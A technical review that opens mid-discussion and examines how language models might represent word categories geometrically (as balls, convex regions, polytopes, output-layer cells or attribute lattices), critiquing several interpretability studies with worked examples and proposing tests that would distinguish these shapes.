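This procedure gives an average recall of about 91% whatever the words are. If the 10 birds that set the radius and one test bird are picked at random from the same list, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the farthest from the centre, so the test bird has a 1/11 chance of falling outside the ball. The same is true of 40 words picked at random from the vocabulary, but their ball would also contain about 91% of all the other words. High recall is therefore informative only if the ball also excludes non-members.

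Precision, the share of words in the ball that are birds, depends on how many non-members the researcher tries. If the ball contains 9 of the 10 test birds and 6 of the 200 near non-members, precision is 9/15, or 60%. If the researcher instead tries 40,000 other tokens and the ball contains only 0.1% of them (40 tokens), precision falls to 9/49, or 18%. Researchers should therefore report the share of non-members inside the ball, separately for near non-members and for the rest of the vocabulary.

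Ten test birds are also too few to measure recall precisely, since a score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall between about 56% and almost 100%. Repeating the split with different test birds makes better use of the list but doesn't add any birds. For small categories, like those in Rosch's 1973 norms, which average six items, a researcher can leave out one word at a time and fit the ball to the others.

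### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is a large number of random word sets, each with the same mix of word frequencies and lengths as the bird words. The researcher runs all five steps on every set. If hardly any random set's ball excludes outsiders as well as the birds' ball does, frequency and length don't explain the result.

Shuffling the labels is a stricter comparison. The researcher pools the words from all the categories and randomly reassigns them to groups of the original sizes. Most of the words in these norms are concrete nouns, so this baseline controls for anything that such nouns have in common. If the ball for a shuffled group excludes the other groups as effectively as the birds' ball does, some information about the test words has probably leaked into the fitting.

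A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and accepts the word if the total is high enough, so its boundary is flat. When all vectors have the same length, a ball accepts the same words as a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the ball's centre. A linear classifier can tilt its boundary to exclude nearby non-members. If it does much better than the ball on the held-out words, the category is separable from other words, but a ball around its centroid is a poor way to separate it.

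| Result on held-out words | Closeness | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Birds are no nearer the centre than matched random words are | Not supported | Fails |
| Birds are nearer on average, but so are many unrelated words | Supported | Fails |
| The ball excludes unrelated words but includes "nest" and "trout" | Supported | Fails for birds, though it may hold for a wider theme |
| The ball excludes both unrelated words and near non-members | Supported | Supported |
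| The ball fails but the linear classifier succeeds | Depends on the distances | Fails for a ball around the centroid |

*Bag of Dims* suggests how much a trained classifier might add. It passed each token in the vocabulary through a model once, without context, and identified 175 semantic categories by reading each dimension separately. The mean AUC (the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member) was 0.80. A trained classifier raised it by only 0.018.

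An AUC of 0.80 supports the claim that members tend to lie closer to the center than non-members, but it is far from showing that a ball can contain the members and exclude the non-members. If member and non-member scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that accepts 90% of members also accepts about 54% of non-members.

### Do models group words as people do?

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, along with the older word2vec and GloVe vectors. They ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories, then compared the clusters with those categories. They did this for the token embeddings and for the hidden states in every layer, using the prompt "This is a" followed by the word. When a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

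Their main score is adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Mutual information measures how much knowing a word's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its category. Since even random clusters match categories to some extent, AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (I − expected I) / (H − expected I)

Here I is the mutual information, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a word's group before we know anything about the word. A perfect match scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average.

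For example, suppose the categories are {robin, sparrow} and {chair, table}, and an algorithm also returns two pairs. In a random pairing, "robin" is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three words. One pairing matches the categories and gives 1 bit of mutual information, while the other two give none, so the expected value is 1/3 bit. The entropy H is 1 bit. The matching pairing therefore has an AMI of (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1, and the other two have an AMI of (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

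Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for token embeddings, rising to about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared in roughly the first fifth of training.

But the detailed results for token embeddings are much lower. Across the three sets of norms, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27, and Llama 3 8B between 0.02 and 0.04. No model in the table scores above 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The table also contains negative values of normalised mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative, so some of its columns may be mislabelled.

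If the lower figures are right, the token embeddings of Llama 3 8B barely reflect these categories. One possible reason is that the words in the norms average 2.19 tokens each in Llama's vocabulary, so averaging each word's token embeddings may mostly group words that share a token. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the number of tokens and their results, but repeating the test with single-token words would be the best way to settle whether multi-token words are the cause.

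The scores for hidden states are better evidence of closeness, although choosing each model's best layer after seeing the results makes them somewhat higher than they would be on new words. They provide little evidence about enclosure, because Shani and colleagues clustered only words from the norms, so a word such as "invoice" could not end up among the birds, and there was no radius to test.

Shani and colleagues also compared the human categories with k-means clusters. For each grouping, they added the mutual information between words and their groups to the mean squared distance between words and their group's centroid, which is effectively a squared radius. The k-means clusters had lower totals than the human categories, which they interpret as a sign that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. But k-means works by reducing this squared distance, while the people who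 made the categories never saw the vectors. The human categories would therefore probably have higher totals even if each of them fit in a ball.

### Is the centre a prototype?

In Rosch's prototype theory, people organise a category around its best examples. If the centre of the bird region were a prototype in this sense, "robin" should be nearer to it than "penguin". Shani and colleagues tested this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). These are some of their results for the two larger sets of norms:

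| Model | Token embeddings, Rosch 1975 | Token embeddings, McCloskey and Glucksberg | Best clustering layer, Rosch 1975 | Best clustering layer, McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
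| GPT-2 Medium | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

In most models, the correlation between distance and typicality was below 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in rank, so distance barely distinguishes typical members from atypical ones. Correlations were generally even lower in the layers that grouped words best. A ball could therefore enclose birds without having a typical bird near its centre.

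How strongly this counts against a prototype at the centre depends on what Shani and colleagues measured. In their method section, they write that they compared each item with the name of its category, such as "robin" with "bird", but in the captions of their results, they write that they compared it with the centroid. The centroid is the centre of a fitted ball, but the vector for "bird" may be some way from it. They also write in the captions that higher human scores mean less typical items, so a positive correlation would mean that atypical items are closer. In the discussion, however, they treat positive correlations as agreement with people, so the scores were probably reversed at some point.

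Combining categories may also have weakened the correlations. For the 552 items in Rosch's 1975 norms, a correlation of 0.084 is marked as statistically significant but 0.082 is not. The threshold for about 550 data points falls between these values, which implies that each correlation covers all ten categories at once. Suppose a typical and an atypical bird have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to their category, while a typical and an atypical vehicle have 0.3 and 0.2. The typical item has the higher similarity within each category, but the correlation between similarity and typicality across all four items is only 0.45.

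Words with several senses could blur the results further. Shani and colleagues consider this unlikely because most of their words are concrete nouns, but the median word has two senses in WordNet, and "block" has 28. A more informative test would measure each word's distance from the centroid of its category's other members, calculate the correlation within each category, and account for word frequency.

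Other methods suggest that models do represent finer distinctions. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the hidden states from which it predicted the matching word. Similarities between these hidden states correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of word vectors. The ratings measure similarity, not typicality, but the difference between the two correlations shows that the choice of vectors can matter a great deal.

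The prompt also affects the measured similarities. Xu and colleagues varied the number of worked examples before each description and compared each resulting pattern of similarities with the pattern from 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. A centre and radius measured with a single short prompt may therefore not hold for other prompts.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested typicality in Italian by measuring how predictable text was to a model, not by measuring distances. Llama 3.2 3B identified the typical item 47% of the time when items differed little in how readily they came to people's minds, and 61% when they differed a lot. This suggests limited sensitivity to typicality.

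### Classifying by the nearest centre

A simpler test, which needs no radius, is to average a few examples of each of two concepts and assign each new example to the nearer average. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, did this with a vision network and 1,000 kinds of object that it had not been trained on. The rule chose correctly between two kinds of object 98.6% of the time when it used five pictures of each, and 92.0% of the time when it used one.

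They also derived a formula that predicts the error rate for examples of concept a when the alternative is concept b. Its main terms are:

SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(D × m) + O_b/m + O_a)

The error rate is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds the SNR, or signal-to-noise ratio. The number of examples of each concept is m. The other terms describe the geometry:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by the squared radius of concept a.
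- B, the bias, is the squared radius of b divided by that of a, minus 1. It is negative when a is the wider concept.
- D, the dimension, is the effective number of directions in which examples of a vary.
- O_a and O_b, the overlaps, measure how much each concept varies along the line between the centres.

The hypothetical birds, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each other, have a squared radius of about 0.8. If fish have the same cosine similarity to each other and are at right angles to birds, the squared distance between the centres is 0.4, so S = 0.5. The formula then predicts these error rates for birds:

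| Geometry | One example of each | Five examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| D = 10, equal radii, no overlap | 21% | 4% |
| D = 100, equal radii, no overlap | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| D = 10, equal radii, both overlaps 0.01 | 24% | 8% |
| D = 10, fish have half the squared radius, no overlap | 50% | 8% |

More directions of variation help because variation along the line between the centres becomes a smaller share of the total. More examples reduce every source of error except O_a. If birds vary along the line towards fish, some will always be on the wrong side of the boundary. A linear classifier that accounts for the variation can do better.

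In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied this theory to several layers of Llama 3 8B and confirmed that it also works for an OpenAI text-embedding model. They found that the geometric properties vary across layers in ways unique to language models.

Accuracy can rise from one layer to the next because the centres move apart, which makes a ball of fixed size better at excluding other concepts. It can also rise because examples spread over more directions, in which case the balls can stay just as wide. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex came from the distance between centres, while those between most layers of artificial vision networks came from the number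 of dimensions.

High accuracy in these tests is evidence that words lie close to their own category, but it doesn't establish that a ball can enclose the category's words and exclude others. The rule can't reject a word as neither bird nor fish, so it has to assign "nest" to one of them.

### Convexity as a weaker test

A category that doesn't fit in a ball might still occupy a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two ways to measure convexity and applies both to networks for images, sound, movement, medical scans and text.

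For Euclidean convexity, they took the hidden states of two inputs that the model put in the same class and chose ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They passed each point through the remaining layers and counted how many ended up in that class. If eight did, the pair scored 0.8.

To measure graph convexity, they linked each hidden state to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate points on the path that belong to the class. If the path from "robin" to "penguin" ran through "sparrow", "nest" and "gull", it would score 2/3. This measure allows for curved regions, since the path doesn't have to be straight.

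The text experiment used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and about 18,000 online newsgroup posts on 20 topics. A linear classifier on the model's last layer identified the topic correctly 60% of the time. Graph convexity stayed roughly constant across the layers, while Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half. With shuffled labels, graph convexity was about 5%, as expected for 20 topics, and the scores with the real labels were well above that.

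Euclidean convexity always reaches 100% in the last layer, whatever the model has learned. The classifier gives each topic a score that changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If "baseball" has the highest score at both ends of a line, it must also have the highest score everywhere in between. So only the convexity measurements from earlier layers are informative.

After Tětková and colleagues trained the whole model on the topics, its accuracy rose to about 69% and its regions became more convex. Across all data types, classes that were more convex before this training tended to be recognised better afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. A follow-up paper, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity in vision models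 also correlates with how well the models match human behaviour.

These results support the view that concepts are regions, but they are weak evidence that those regions are balls. The text experiment used the topics of whole posts as concepts, and the model's own classifier determined the boundaries. Convex regions can also be long, flat or unbounded rather than ball-shaped. Hernández-Conde argues that even convexity is too strict a requirement for concepts.

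### Graded and nested categories

A single radius makes every word either a member or a non-member, but people are less certain about "bandaid" as clothing than about "dress". *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* proposes a graded alternative in which each point in a region has a density, and the points above any chosen density must form a convex set. If density depended only on distance from the centre, these sets would be nested balls around that centre.

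A researcher could test a graded version by estimating, for each distance from the centre, the probability that people would call a word a member. They could then use McCloskey and Glucksberg's membership ratings to check whether borderline words are farther out. The weak typicality correlations give little reason to expect a close match between distance and membership.

Nested categories cause a different problem, because a robin is also a bird and an animal. Suppose again that all tokens are 1 unit from the overall centroid and that birds have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each other. Suppose also that birds have an average cosine similarity of 0.1 to other animals, as other animals do to each other, and that unrelated words have 0. If both categories are large and birds are a small share of animals, the distances are:

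| Word | Distance from the bird centre | Distance from the animal centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Other animal | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated word | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Around the bird centre, a radius of 0.95 selects the birds and a radius of 1.05 selects all the animals. The radius that appears correct therefore depends on the non-members in the test. If a researcher compares birds only with unrelated words, a radius of 1.05 separates the two groups perfectly, even though the ball also contains the other animals, such as trout and squirrels.

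The bird ball does not fit inside the animal ball either. Their centres are 0.32 apart and the bird ball has a radius of 0.89, so the animal ball would need a radius of at least 1.21 to contain it. An animal ball that large would also contain the unrelated words, while one with a radius of 1 includes all the birds and excludes the unrelated words. The parts of the bird ball that extend beyond this smaller animal ball contain no birds, so a test of nesting should count the bird words inside the animal ball instead of comparing the two balls.

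Boxes can represent nesting more flexibly than balls because a box can have a different width in each dimension, so a narrow class can share some of its limits with a broader one. *Box embeddings for extending ontologies* trains a model to represent classes of molecules as boxes, with molecules as points inside them. The training imposes the shape, as it does with the nested balls that Dong and colleagues built. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) instead extends the idea of concepts as directions to categories such as animals, which have no natural opposite.

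## Polytopes and cells as rival shapes

Besides balls, researchers have proposed that concepts are directions, polytopes (many-dimensional shapes with flat sides) or cells, which have flat walls and together fill the whole space. Most of these proposals concern the end of the model, where the last hidden state and the unembedding vectors determine the next token.

### Why a concept might be a direction

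The softmax formula turns each token's score, h · w, into a probability, where h is the last hidden state and w is the token's unembedding vector:

P(token) = exp(h · w of that token) / Σ exp(h · w)

The sum includes every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the unembedding vectors "robin" (4, 1), "sparrow" (1, 4) and "chair" (−2, −2). The hidden state (0.5, 0) gives them scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, and therefore probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%.

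Adding (0.1, 0.1) to the hidden state raises both birds' scores by 0.5 and lowers the score of "chair" by 0.4. The odds of either bird against "chair" grow by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, while the odds of "robin" against "sparrow" stay the same. Moving in the direction (1, 1) makes a bird more likely from any starting point, because the change in the scores depends only on the added vector and the unembedding vectors.

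The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that models represent concepts as directions. Early versions concerned pairs of opposites such as male and female, where the same direction runs from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".

The model's predictions also don't determine which regions are round at the output end. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every hidden state, all the scores in the softmax formula stay the same, and so do the predictions. But "robin" and "sparrow" are now 6.7 apart instead of 4.2, and any circle has become an ellipse. Flat walls stay flat under such a change and convex regions stay convex, so polytopes and cells don't have this problem.

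Park and colleagues choose one of these equivalent versions of the space by whitening the unembedding vectors. The dot product of the whitened vectors is their estimate of the causal inner product, which puts independent concepts, such as the sex of the person described and the language of the text, at right angles.

### From directions to polytopes

Since opposed pairs of words can't define a direction for "animal", Park and colleagues require that moving along the animal direction makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If "cat" had a larger dot product with the direction than "dog", moving along it would favour cats over dogs. So all animal words must have the same dot product, and all other words must share a lower one, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. The vector for "animal" points in this direction, and its length is how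 far the animal words lie along it.

In this ideal case, the animal words all lie on one flat surface at right angles to the animal vector. They can spread any distance along that surface, whereas a ball would limit them in every direction. The theory also makes every animal an equally good example, so it can't explain why some animals are more typical than others. Park and colleagues expect real models to match the theory only approximately, with the animal words scattered a little on either side of the surface.

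They represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the convex hull of the four vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them, here a tetrahedron. If the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities, the vectors must form a simplex. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, for example, the model couldn't make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird.

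Each corner of this polytope stands for a whole kind of animal, so the polytope is not a container for individual animal words. The convex hull of the words' own vectors would not work as a test of enclosure. A hull built from 50 birds' vectors would leave out almost any 51st bird, because so few points in thousands of dimensions form a simplex that a new point will almost never lie exactly within.

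The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Making "animal" more likely shouldn't change the odds between mammals and birds, so the animal vector should be at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It should also be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The mammal and bird vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they share the animal part.

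Balls can satisfy the same condition. In the earlier example of birds among other animals, the dot product of the bird centre and the animal centre is 0.1, which is also the squared length of the animal centre. The step from the animal centre to the bird centre is therefore at right angles to the animal centre, so right angles between levels don't distinguish balls from polytopes.

### The WordNet tests

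Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma-2B, which represents about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal values, far from the values of other words.

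In the main test, the researchers used 70% of a category's words to find its vector and the other 30% to check it. They scaled the results so that members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. For most categories, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members also scored close to 0. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

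They also tried the plain mean of each category's vectors, which would be the centre if the category were a ball. Members' scores varied more along the mean than along the tilted direction found by discriminant analysis, so a boundary based on the mean is less precise.

Another test added the vector for a contrast, such as the one from plants to animals, and compared its effect on that contrast with its effect on a narrower one. The figures are changes in the logarithm of the odds, with standard deviations across pairs of tokens:

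| Added contrast | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal against a plant by about 170. The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, but the odds for an individual pair, such as one mammal against one reptile, typically change by a factor of three or more. These figures follow from the dot products alone, so the researchers didn't need to generate any text. They estimated these vectors from all of each category's words, including the words they measured.

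### The objection from nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the polytopes and right angles reveal nothing about meaning, because random data produces them too. They ran Park and colleagues' code on word lists described in an earlier version of the paper, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One set of lists covered six emotions, including joy and sadness. Another had five meaningless categories of about 100 random words each, such as "toaster" and "penguin". The nonsense categories also formed simplices and right angles, as did categories built from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

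Their explanation starts from whitening, which leaves most unrelated vectors nearly at right angles in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The averages of two unrelated word lists are then nearly at right angles too, so a few such averages always form a simplex.

A category's mean can be at right angles to the step from it to a subcategory even when the words in the category have nothing in common. Suppose that "toaster" is (1, 0) and "penguin" is (0, 1), that a made-up category contains both, and that its subcategory contains only "toaster". The category's mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the step from there to the subcategory is (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the mean.

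Park and colleagues' final version doesn't mention the critics, but an appendix derives the same effect and the paper includes controls for it. Together with the critics' experiments, these controls show which results depend on meaning:

| Result for real categories | Do meaningless categories or shuffled vectors reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| The category vectors form a simplex | Yes |
| A category is at right angles to the step to its subcategory, using all the words | Yes |
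| The same right angle, using a separate random 70% of each category's words | No, the shuffled vectors give a cosine of about −0.2 |
| Related categories, such as mammals and birds, have similar vectors | No |
| Unused members score close to 1 | No |

The objection therefore removes the evidence based on simplices and most of the evidence based on right angles, but it does not affect the evidence that a shared direction identifies new members of a category.

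The third row adds little support for the right angles, because a cosine of −0.2 is about what we would expect from random vectors when the samples overlap only partly. With plain averages, the cosine would be −0.24 for a subcategory with half of the parent category's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. Real categories don't show this effect because their words share a common direction, which we can detect in different samples.

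Once that direction exists, almost any subset produces the right angle. If every animal word lies equally far along the animal vector, so does the mean of any group of animals, such as those whose names begin with "b". Right angles are therefore weak evidence that the model represents a natural hierarchy.

The critics' argument about joy and sadness is less convincing. They treated a right angle between the two vectors as a sign that whitening distorts meaning, because they expected the vectors to point in opposite directions. But opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have similar vectors, so there was little reason to expect that. The critics also write that the right angle makes it impossible to steer a model both ways. In Park and colleagues' theory, however, an operator would steer along the difference between the two vectors, in either direction.

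### How the output layer cuts space into cells

Suppose the model always chooses the token with the highest score. Each hidden state then belongs to one token, and all the hidden states that belong to the same token form its cell. In the example with three tokens, "robin" beats "sparrow" when

4x + y > x + 4y, which simplifies to x > y.

It scores higher than "chair" when 2x + y > 0, and "sparrow" scores higher than "chair" when x + 2y > 0. Each boundary is a straight line through the origin, so the cells are three wedges that meet there.

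In higher dimensions, the lines become flat walls, and every cell is still convex. If the output layer adds no constant (bias) to the scores, each cell is also a cone, because multiplying a hidden state by any positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, so the same token still scores highest. Unlike a ball, such a cell extends outward without limit.

A cell is the set of points closest to a token's vector, called a Voronoi cell, only if all the token vectors have the same length. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes cells as Voronoi cells for models with a shared input and output table. The paper states the equal-length condition in the derivation but omits it from the later definition.

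The hidden state (0.5, 0) is closest to "chair" of the three vectors, at a distance of 3.2, compared with 3.6 for "robin". But "robin" has the highest score because its vector is longer. Since the lengths of output vectors vary with word frequency, a researcher who assigned hidden states to the nearest token would sometimes get the model's prediction wrong.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, correct for length. They give each token a centre at half its unembedding vector, c = w/2, and a weight of b + |w|²/4, where b is the token's bias. A hidden state z belongs to the token with the smallest value of

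|z − c|² − weight

This equals |z|² minus the token's score, so the highest-scoring token has the smallest value. Mathematicians call the resulting division of space a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram or power diagram.

The weight acts as the squared radius of a sphere, so each token has a sphere with a known centre and radius. For "robin", the centre is (2, 0.5) and the radius is 2.06. The sphere only helps determine where the walls of the token's cell go, and the cell can extend beyond it. For example, the point (2, −3) belongs to "robin" although it is 3.5 from the centre.

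Any model with an output layer of this kind has these cells, even before training, so their existence is not evidence of how a model organises concepts.

### Is a category a union of cells?

Ma and Wolfinger define a single concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells. Birds would occupy the cells for "robin", "sparrow" and so on. Such a union doesn't have to be convex, as the three-token example shows:

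| Hidden state | Score for "robin" | Score for "sparrow" | Score for "chair" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −3) | 5 | −10 | 2 | robin |
| (−3, 2) | −10 | 5 | 2 | sparrow |
| (−0.5, −0.5), halfway between them | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2 | chair |

A straight path from one bird cell to another can pass through a cell unrelated to birds. In this example, the line x + y = 0 separates the birds' unembedding vectors from that of "chair", but no straight line separates the two bird cells from the "chair" cell. Separating tokens' vectors with a hyperplane therefore doesn't show that a hyperplane can separate their cells.

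Ma and Wolfinger prove that a wall always separates two individual cells, and they give a condition, which a computer can check, for a wall to separate two unions of cells. As stated, the condition requires a gap between the two categories. But most current models leave out biases, and without biases every non-empty cell reaches the origin, so there can be no gap. Even if the regions may touch, the condition is very demanding, because a single wall could separate the bird cells from all other cells only if the bird cells filled an entire half of the space.

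Cells also differ from concepts because each cell corresponds to a predicted next word, not to the subject of the text. After "The bird sat on the", the hidden state will probably be in the cell for "branch" or "fence". A single city can also have several cells. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Ma and Wolfinger labelled each layer's hidden state by running it through the remaining layers without any further information from the other tokens. The token "Paris" without a leading space ranked first around layers 20 to 25, but " Paris" with a space ranked first at the end.

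Their experiments tested the proposal only indirectly. They trained linear classifiers to separate two categories of single-token words and compared three ways of representing the words. These are the average error rates over 500 runs:

| Representation | Phi-2, animals and plants | Phi-2, events and cognition | Gemma-2-2B, animals and plants | Gemma-2-2B, events and cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
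| Whitened unembedding vectors, as in Park and colleagues | 12.1% | 21.3% | **8.7%** | 21.8% |
| Last hidden states, as in the lattice hypothesis | 14.5% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 22.6% |
| Laguerre cells | **11.1%** | **18.0%** | 10.8% | **20.6%** |

With shuffled categories, the error was about 50% for all three. The differences between the cells and the whitened vectors were small, and the whitened vectors did better on animals and plants in Gemma. More importantly, the classifiers separated points, not cells. Each point combined a cell's centre with one extra number, |c|² minus the weight. By Ma and Wolfinger's formulas, this number is the negative of the token's bias. In a model without biases, it is zero for every token, so the classifier uses only the ordinary unembedding vectors.

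### Can one cell contain another?

Ma and Wolfinger also use the centres and weights to look for hierarchies. They define how much "animal" dominates "dog" as the weight of "animal", minus the weight of "dog", minus the squared distance between their centres. They argue that a positive score means the cell for "dog" lies inside the cell for "animal".

This can't be right, because two cells never overlap. Suppose "animal" is (3, 3) and "dog" is (2, 1), with no biases. The domination score is 4.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 2, which is positive. But the hidden state (1, −1) gives "dog" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0, so it is in the cell for "dog". The proof compares the two tokens at only one point, the centre for "dog", and wrongly extends the result to the whole cell.

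The domination score can also change when the model's predictions don't. Subtracting 5 from the first coordinate of every unembedding vector shifts all the logits for a given hidden state by the same amount, so the cells stay where they are, but the domination score falls from 2 to −0.5.

The score might still be a useful sign of which word is more general. Ma and Wolfinger counted a word as belonging to a category if the category's name dominated the word more than that name dominated random tokens on average. In Phi-2, this test identified 73% of animals, 88% of plants, 72% of events and 59% of cognition words, compared with about 51% by chance. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it identified over 90% of animals and plants but only 45% of cognition words, which is below chance.

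Vector length could explain some of this success. Without biases, the domination score is half the dot product of the two vectors minus half the squared length of the member's vector, so words with short vectors pass more easily. A fairer test would compare animals with other words whose vectors are equally long.

### How close hidden states are to the walls

If concepts naturally occupied cells, hidden states might gather deep inside them. Mabrok measured this depth by the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. The study used about 1,800 hidden states from Wikipedia text in each of six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

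The median margin ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 across the six models and was somewhat higher in the larger ones. Depending on the model, 40% to 51% of hidden states had a margin below 0.5, which means the top token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. In every model, about 5% of hidden states had margins below roughly 0.05. The walls between cells therefore run through crowded parts of the space rather than through empty gaps between groups.

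The distance to the wall between the top two tokens is the margin divided by the length of the difference between their unembedding vectors. At (2, −3), "robin" leads "chair" by 3 points, and the difference between their vectors has a length of 6.7, so the wall is 0.45 away.

Mabrok also derived a law that the share of hidden states with a margin below a small threshold should grow in proportion to that threshold, and found this pattern in all six models. Almost any smooth distribution of margins that doesn't thin out near zero would produce the same pattern, so the result is compatible with Mabrok's theory but isn't strong evidence for it.

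### Concepts as overlapping attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds regions from attributes rather than tokens. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold. The points beyond the threshold have the attribute and form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. For example, "bird" could combine "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and "eagle" could add "can hunt".

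These regions are always convex, and they nest easily because each added attribute shrinks the region. They form a lattice, meaning that any two concepts have a largest concept contained in both and a smallest concept containing both. The smallest concept containing dogs and wolves usually also includes the space between their regions, whereas in a union of cells that space may belong to something else.

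A weakness of the approach is that few everyday categories have strict definitions. A penguin, for example, would fall outside the "bird" region because it can't fly.

The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and words from five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o listed the attributes and recorded which words had them. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, directions from discriminant analysis identified the attributes with an F-score of 82.5, compared with 63.7 for a baseline using averages and 45.3 for random guessing. This is further evidence that tilted walls separate words better than centroids do.

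To test whether one concept includes another, the paper gives each concept a profile, π, which lists how far its vectors extend in each attribute's direction. It rescales every profile to length 1 and then calculates:

Inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(π_B) σ(π_A) / Σ φ(π_B)

The sums run over the attributes. The function φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns A's value for each attribute into a number between 0 and 1.

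Suppose the profile of "bird" is 0.8 for "can fly" and −0.6 for "has fur". The weights are 1.17 and 0.44, and the values of σ are 0.69 and 0.35, so the inclusion of "bird" in itself is only 0.60. No score can exceed 0.73, because no entry in a profile of length 1 is greater than 1. The formula therefore measures how well two profiles match, not whether one region lies inside another.

Inclusion scores based on discriminant analysis recovered WordNet's hierarchy with F-scores between 57.1 and 77.1, and beat a baseline that used averages in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. But when Ma and Wolfinger rebuilt the test with their own word lists, the lattice method identified only 42% to 56% of category members in Phi-2, which is close to chance. The two tests used different models and words, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the method may not work reliably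 in new settings.

### Measurements that would tell the shapes apart

A ball and a half-space can contain exactly the same tokens, so token positions alone can't determine which shape is correct. The shapes differ in which points they include between and beyond the tokens, so a researcher has to test whether the model treats points there as part of the concept.

| Measurement | Ball | Half-space | Single cell without biases | Union of cells |
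|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between two members | Inside | Inside | Inside | Can be outside |
| Far beyond the members in the concept's direction | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Halfway between two points on the boundary | Inside | On the boundary | On the boundary if both points are on the same wall, otherwise inside | Can be outside |
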